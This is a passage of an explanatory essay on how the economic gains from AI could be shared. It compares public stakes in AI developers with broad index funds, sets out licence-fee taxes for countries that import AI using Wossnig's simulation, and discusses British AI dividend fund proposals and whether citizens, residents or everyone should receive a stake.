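The broad index pays the same in both cases because it includes whichever companies gain. If there is a one-in-four chance that developers keep the gains, the AI-only stake also pays $15,600 on average, but there is a three-in-four chance that it will pay less than half of what it paid at the start.

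Suppose a translator who earns $50,000 a year loses her job to AI in both cases and finds another that pays $35,000. The index pays her an extra $3,600, which replaces about a quarter of her lost wages. With the AI-only stake, she ends up $21,000 a year ahead if developers keep the gains. If they don't, she loses $7,200 of her yearly payment on top of the $15,000 in wages.

If most of the gains went to customers through lower prices instead, neither stake would pay much more, and cheaper goods would be her main compensation.

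A fund under the Sanders bill would also hold chipmakers and later entrants, but not a bank or retailer that used AI to cut costs. Its holdings might lose value together. Prospect describes how Nvidia invests in AI companies that then spend the money on Nvidia's chips, so holding both Nvidia and those companies gives less protection than it seems to.

A broad index already depends heavily on large technology companies. According to Prospect, seven of them make up roughly a third of the S&P 500. If those seven lost half their value and other shares held steady, the index would fall by about 17%, and a $12,000 payment would eventually drop to about $10,000. Their value doesn't depend only on AI, though, since most of them earn their profits mainly from older businesses such as phones, software and advertising.

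OpenAI's proposed public wealth fund could invest in both AI companies and the businesses that adopt AI, according to a passage quoted by Futurism. Futurism objects that this would tie the public's wellbeing to the technology industry's booms and busts. The objection applies much more strongly to a fund that owns only AI developers, but even a broad fund would lose value if a fall in AI shares set off a recession.

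A broad portfolio would also weaken the conflict of interest. Suppose a security rule costs AI developers $10 billion in profit and saves other companies $15 billion by preventing cyberattacks. A fund that owns only a 50% stake in the developers would lose $5 billion, while a fund that owns a tenth of every company would gain $0.5 billion. The broad fund would still benefit from anything that raised overall profits, including lower wages.

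The broad fund would have only a tenth of the votes at each AI company. This would give it much less control than the bill's supporters want, unless the government also held golden shares in the leading developers.

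## Countries that import their automation

The United States can consider taking a half stake in each of the leading AI companies because most of them are American. A government can order a company to issue shares only if the company falls under its law, and few countries other than the United States and China have a large AI developer. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but it belongs to Alphabet, and Parliament can't make Alphabet issue shares to British citizens. The New Statesman argues that Britain can't even begin the American debate about public stakes because it lacks domestic AI companies.

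Britain could take a half share in a foreign developer's British subsidiary, but that share might be worth very little. Suppose the subsidiary sells £100 million of AI services a year in Britain, spends £60 million on servers, electricity and staff, and pays its American parent a £40 million licence fee for using the model. It would have no profit left to share with citizens.

Some of the gains from automation stay in the country. If a British insurer spends £3 million on AI to replace staff who earned £10 million, the £7 million it saves goes to its owners or customers, many of them British. A public fund that owned British companies would get part of that saving. It would get none of the £3 million that is paid abroad in licence fees, and those fees will grow if AI developers gain the power to raise their prices. Growiec and colleagues point out that, for a country's residents, profits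 that go to foreigners have the same effect as profits that go to AI systems acting on their own.

### A model of owners and importers

In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Leonard Wossnig, a computer scientist at University College London, compares countries that own AI with countries that import it. His model has 2,000 households, a business sector, a government and the rest of the world. Every payment by one is income for another, so money can't appear from nowhere. Robots gradually take over routine work, and AI later takes over skilled office work. Some households keep earning higher returns than others, which concentrates wealth.

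In Wossnig's model, the AI's owner charges more than the AI costs to run. Wossnig sets the difference, called rent, at a quarter of the value added in the part of the economy that uses AI, or about 13% of all output. One setting in the model controls whether the rent goes to residents, as in the United States, or leaves the country as a licence fee, as in Britain.

He first tested taxes in a simpler version with no separate AI rent. Without any taxes, the Gini coefficient for wealth settled at about 0.63. An income tax that funded a UBI lowered it to about 0.58, while a yearly wealth tax lowered it to about 0.19 at a 1% rate and about 0.15 at 2%.

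These results make the wealth tax look better than it is. Households pay part of it in shares, which the state keeps, and by the end the state owns a fund worth five to seven years of output. The tax is therefore partly an equity levy, and the 0.15 figure covers only privately held wealth. A wealth Gini also leaves out most of the effect of a UBI.

Wossnig also tried a citizens' fund that pays the state's dividends out equally, which is close to UBC. In that run, he combined the fund with a UBI and an income tax of only 15%. The government ended up deep in debt because the tax was too low to cover its spending, not because of the fund.

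He then added the AI rent and changed only where its owner lived. The wealth Gini was about 0.60 in the country that owned the AI and 0.54 in the country that imported it. The importer looks more equal because the people who gain most live somewhere else. In the owner country, a 5% wealth tax removed the difference. An importer can't do the same because it can't tax the wealth of people who live abroad.

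In the basic model, the foreign owner spent its licence fees on businesses in the importing country and ended up with about 70% of that country's capital. This figure is one of the least reliable in the paper, because the model has no foreign trade and the owner can spend the fees only on the importer's assets. When Wossnig let the owner take the fees home as goods instead, its share of the capital fell, reaching zero if it took everything. But less investment then stayed in the country, and output fell to about three-quarters of its level in the basic model.

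### Which taxes reach the licence fee?

Companies can deduct the fee as a cost, so a tax on profits does not reach it. In the example of the British subsidiary, a 25% corporation tax raises nothing. A tax at source would work better, because the government collects it where the sale or payment takes place, whoever owns the company. A 10% tax on the subsidiary's sales would raise £10 million, and a 30% withholding tax on the fee would raise £12 million.

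Wossnig's results for the importing country follow the same pattern.

| Policy | Revenue as a share of output | Foreign owner's share of the country's capital |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | 0% | 69% |
| No tax, with most servers abroad | 0% | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% tax on AI revenue | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% withholding tax, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |
| Robot tax and AI revenue tax together | 5.2% | 48% |

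The robot tax is easy to collect because robots can't leave the country while they work there. But anyone can build similar machines, so competition drives down the income from them, while the rent goes to whoever owns the AI model. Wossnig expects a token tax to fail to capture the rent too, because the number of tokens is a poor measure of a service's value and developers decide how to count them. His model doesn't include tokens, so this expectation isn't derived from it.

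At Britain's current output, a withholding tax that raised 4% of output would bring in about £120 billion a year, or about £1,700 for each of its 70 million people. Britain's existing digital services tax takes 2% of some large companies' British revenue and raises only roughly £800 million a year, or about £11 a person.

A company can avoid a tax on its British sales by booking the fees through a low-tax country, but not by moving its servers abroad. If owners can book fees this way, the government's revenue in Wossnig's model falls from 7.6% of output to 5.3%, and foreign ownership rises from 34% to 48%. A tax at source therefore needs strict rules about where a sale took place.

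The tax could also make residents worse off. In another run, the AI's owner responds to taxes by supplying less AI, and output falls to about 78% of its untaxed level. Residents would keep about 87 of every 100 units of output after paying the licence fee if there were no taxes, but at most 78 with them, even if the government captured the whole fee. (These figures leave out the foreign owner's return on domestic businesses, which is close to zero in the model by then.) Wossnig calls the size of this effect illustrative, and it may be too large, because a developer that has already trained its model would lose money by withdrawing it from a country where it still makes a profit after tax.

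Politics may limit these taxes more than economics does. Britain's tax treaty with the United States rules out a withholding tax on most royalties. The US government treats digital taxes as discrimination against American companies and has threatened tariffs in response. Canada has repealed its digital tax, and India has dropped a similar levy.

Competition would shrink the licence fee without provoking the US government. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot let anyone download many of their models, and a British company that runs one on its own servers pays no fee to an American owner. In Wossnig's model, enough competition brings foreign ownership close to zero, but it also leaves the government no rent to tax. Customers benefit from lower prices, but these gains are largely left out of the model.

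All these results depend on AI developers earning a large and lasting rent, which Wossnig assumes rather than estimates. He also assumes the pace of automation, and his model has no recessions. The ranking of the taxes is more believable than the percentages, because it follows mostly from which payments each tax covers.

### Owning part of foreign AI

Growiec and colleagues leave residents' foreign assets out of their equations, although owning such assets is the simplest remedy. Any government can buy shares in Nvidia or Alphabet on the stock market, as Norway's sovereign wealth fund does.

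A useful target is for a country's stake in the world's AI companies to match the fraction of their profits that comes from its customers. If British customers supply 4% of the profits and a British fund owns 4% of the companies, the money that leaves as licence fees comes back as earnings on the shares. At the $14 trillion valuation implied by Sanders's estimate, a 4% stake would cost $560 billion, or $8,000 for each person in Britain. If the fund paid out 4% of its value each year, each person would get $320 a year. British pension funds already own some of these shares, but the people with the largest pensions get most of the benefit.

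If the fund bought the shares at market prices, they would provide insurance but wouldn't capture rent, and the fund would need domestic money to buy them. A plan that City, University of London published in 2018 would have financed a citizens' fund through taxes on wealth, payments by large companies, higher National Insurance contributions, public assets and borrowing. The fund was meant to pay each person £430 a year after ten years and £765 after twenty. At a 4% payout rate, paying £430 requires a fund of £10,750 a person. Building that in ten years would take contributions of about £57 billion a year if the fund started from nothing and earned 5%. The plan also suggests payments of £40 to £60 a week after 25 years, which is at least £2,080 a year. Investment returns alone couldn't raise the annual payment from £765 to that level in five years.

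The British government has instead promised to steer pension money into the country's own AI start-ups, although American companies still dominate the government's AI contracts (Dina, 2026, *UK tech chief wants pension funds to back AI startups*). This may help the start-ups, but it adds to workers' risk rather than insuring them against it. If American developers win the market, British workers could lose wages, and their pensions could lose money on the British start-ups.

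A country with many customers could also demand shares from companies in return for letting them sell there. Lib Dem Voice's *A Liberal answer to artificial intelligence* proposes a Citizens' Ownership Fund that would pay every UK citizen equally. The largest AI developers would contribute shares to the fund as part of the rules for operating in Britain, or in return for using public computing infrastructure.

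Garman's idea of basing contributions on domestic sales could be used to set the size of such a demand. Suppose each country asks for 10% of a company's shares, multiplied by that country's fraction of the company's sales. Britain, with 4% of sales, would get 0.4% of the shares, and all countries together would get 10%. Across the $14 trillion of AI businesses, Britain's stake would be worth $56 billion and would pay about $32 a person each year. A company couldn't reduce what it owed by moving its profits, because the shares would be in the parent company. But Washington would probably object to this at least as strongly as to a digital tax.

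### Britain's proposed AI dividend fund

Liam Byrne, a Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons business and trade committee, wants Britain to charge for what it already controls. In *A Piece of the Machine*, Byrne (2026) proposes a National AI Dividend Fund, a permanent public wealth fund that would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help a private company make money. His *We squandered the North Sea oil windfall* also counts planning permission, research funding and government contracts as public help. The MP Anna Gelderd (2026) has a similar plan for data in *Britain must control the value created from our own data*, under which companies would pay a national fund in licence fees, royalties or shares.

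Byrne would build his fund by expanding the existing Sovereign AI Fund. The law firm CMS puts Britain's commitment to sovereign AI at £500 million, or about £7 a person. If the government invested all of it and paid out 4% a year, everyone would get 29p. Paying everyone £1,000 a year at that rate would take £1.75 trillion, 3,500 times as much.

Grid connections are probably the most valuable thing Britain could sell. Byrne reports that companies such as Microsoft are getting connection dates as late as 2033, and that 315 more data-centre projects had applied by July, though some may be speculative or duplicates. If 5 gigawatts of data centres paid £500 million a year per gigawatt to connect sooner, the fund would receive £2.5 billion a year, or about £36 a person.

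No data centre will pay more for a British connection than it gains from being in Britain instead of, say, Norway. So the charge captures the value of the site, not the licence fees that British customers pay, which leave the country wherever the servers are. Both MPs compare AI to North Sea oil, but Britain could tax the oil heavily no matter who owned the oil companies, because it was under British waters.

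Even a fund built from Britain's oil money might have paid each person little. Britain's chancellor, John Healey, said in October that a fund started when the oil was discovered would now be worth about £1 trillion. That would pay each person about £570 a year. *The 'missing' trillion-pound UK sovereign wealth fund is pure fantasy* (Jessop, 2026) reports that the Treasury assumed the government had invested about £200 billion of oil revenue in global markets. Governments at the time spent that money, so saving it would have meant higher taxes, more borrowing or fewer services. The new Energy Wealth Fund starts with £2 billion, or £29 a person.

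Byrne's fund could still help politically. He cites a King's College London poll in which 65% of people expected AI's benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and only 7% expected everyone to share them fairly. But a payment of a few pounds is unlikely to change many minds. Britain may gain more from using AI well. That depends on energy, grid connections, factories and laboratories, according to Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026). A fund that earned its income from scarce grid connections would lose money whenever Britain built more of them, even though the country would be better off.

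### Citizens, residents or everyone

Who should receive a stake depends partly on its purpose. If it is meant to replace lost wages, it should go to residents, since a foreign nurse in London can lose her job to AI as easily as a British one. If it is meant to protect political standing, citizenship is a more natural test because citizens have the vote. The argument that AI draws on humanity's common inheritance supports a stake for everyone in the world.

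Whether a fund pays citizens or all residents matters most in countries with many migrants. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, where nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, a fund for citizens would leave out most workers. Alaska pays residents, but only after they have lived there for a full calendar year. Its original plan would have paid people more for each year they had lived in the state, but the US Supreme Court struck it down in 1982.

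A large payment to residents would also make immigration more contentious. A stake that paid $12,000 a year would provide more than ten times the average income in the world's poorest countries, and each newcomer would slightly reduce everyone else's share. Voters might respond by admitting fewer people, which would hurt migrants more than a citizens-only fund would.

Greeff (2026) proposes another test in *Input & Output*, under which people would get shares in big technology companies in return for their data and creativity. She values the five largest at more than $12 trillion. If 1% of that went to the roughly 6 billion people who use the internet, each would get shares worth $20. The more than 2 billion people who are offline would get nothing.

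Most remedies for rich countries that import automation would do little for poor ones. Suppose an American bank replaces a call centre in Manila, which paid $10 million in wages, with AI that costs $3 million. The Philippines loses the wages, but the AI is sold in the United States, so a Philippine tax on AI revenue would raise nothing from the sale. Contributions based on domestic sales would fail for the same reason. Buying foreign shares would help, but a government that had to borrow at 10% to buy shares that return 7% would lose money.

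Equal Right proposes a Global AI Commons Fund that would reach these countries. The fund would be partly funded by a levy of 10–15% on AI developers' revenue above $1 billion, which Equal Right expects to raise tens of billions of dollars a year now and hundreds of billions later. Raising $20 billion at 10% would require $200 billion of revenue above the threshold. Split among 8.2 billion people, $20 billion is about $2.40 each, and $300 billion would be about $37. Actual payments would be smaller because part of the money would go to retraining and public services.

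Equal Right leaves open whether to pay the money out at state, national or global level, although that decision matters more than the tax rate. If only Americans shared the $20 billion, each would get $59. No world government exists to collect the levy. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 to let the countries where customers live tax part of the largest companies' profits, but the treaty has never taken effect, largely because the United States didn't support it.

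The hoped-for payout from Sanders's fund, $350 billion a year, comes to about $1,030 for each American, or $43 for each person if the whole world shared it. In Malawi, where output per person is roughly $500 a year, $43 would make a real difference. But American voters would have to agree to give up about $335 billion a year, more than all rich countries together spend on foreign aid.

A smaller transfer could do as much for the very poor. If a tenth of the $350 billion went to the 800 million poorest people, each would get about $44, and each American would still get about $930. But this would be aid rather than a stake, and a later US government could cancel it, just as the Trump administration closed the country's main aid agency in 2025.
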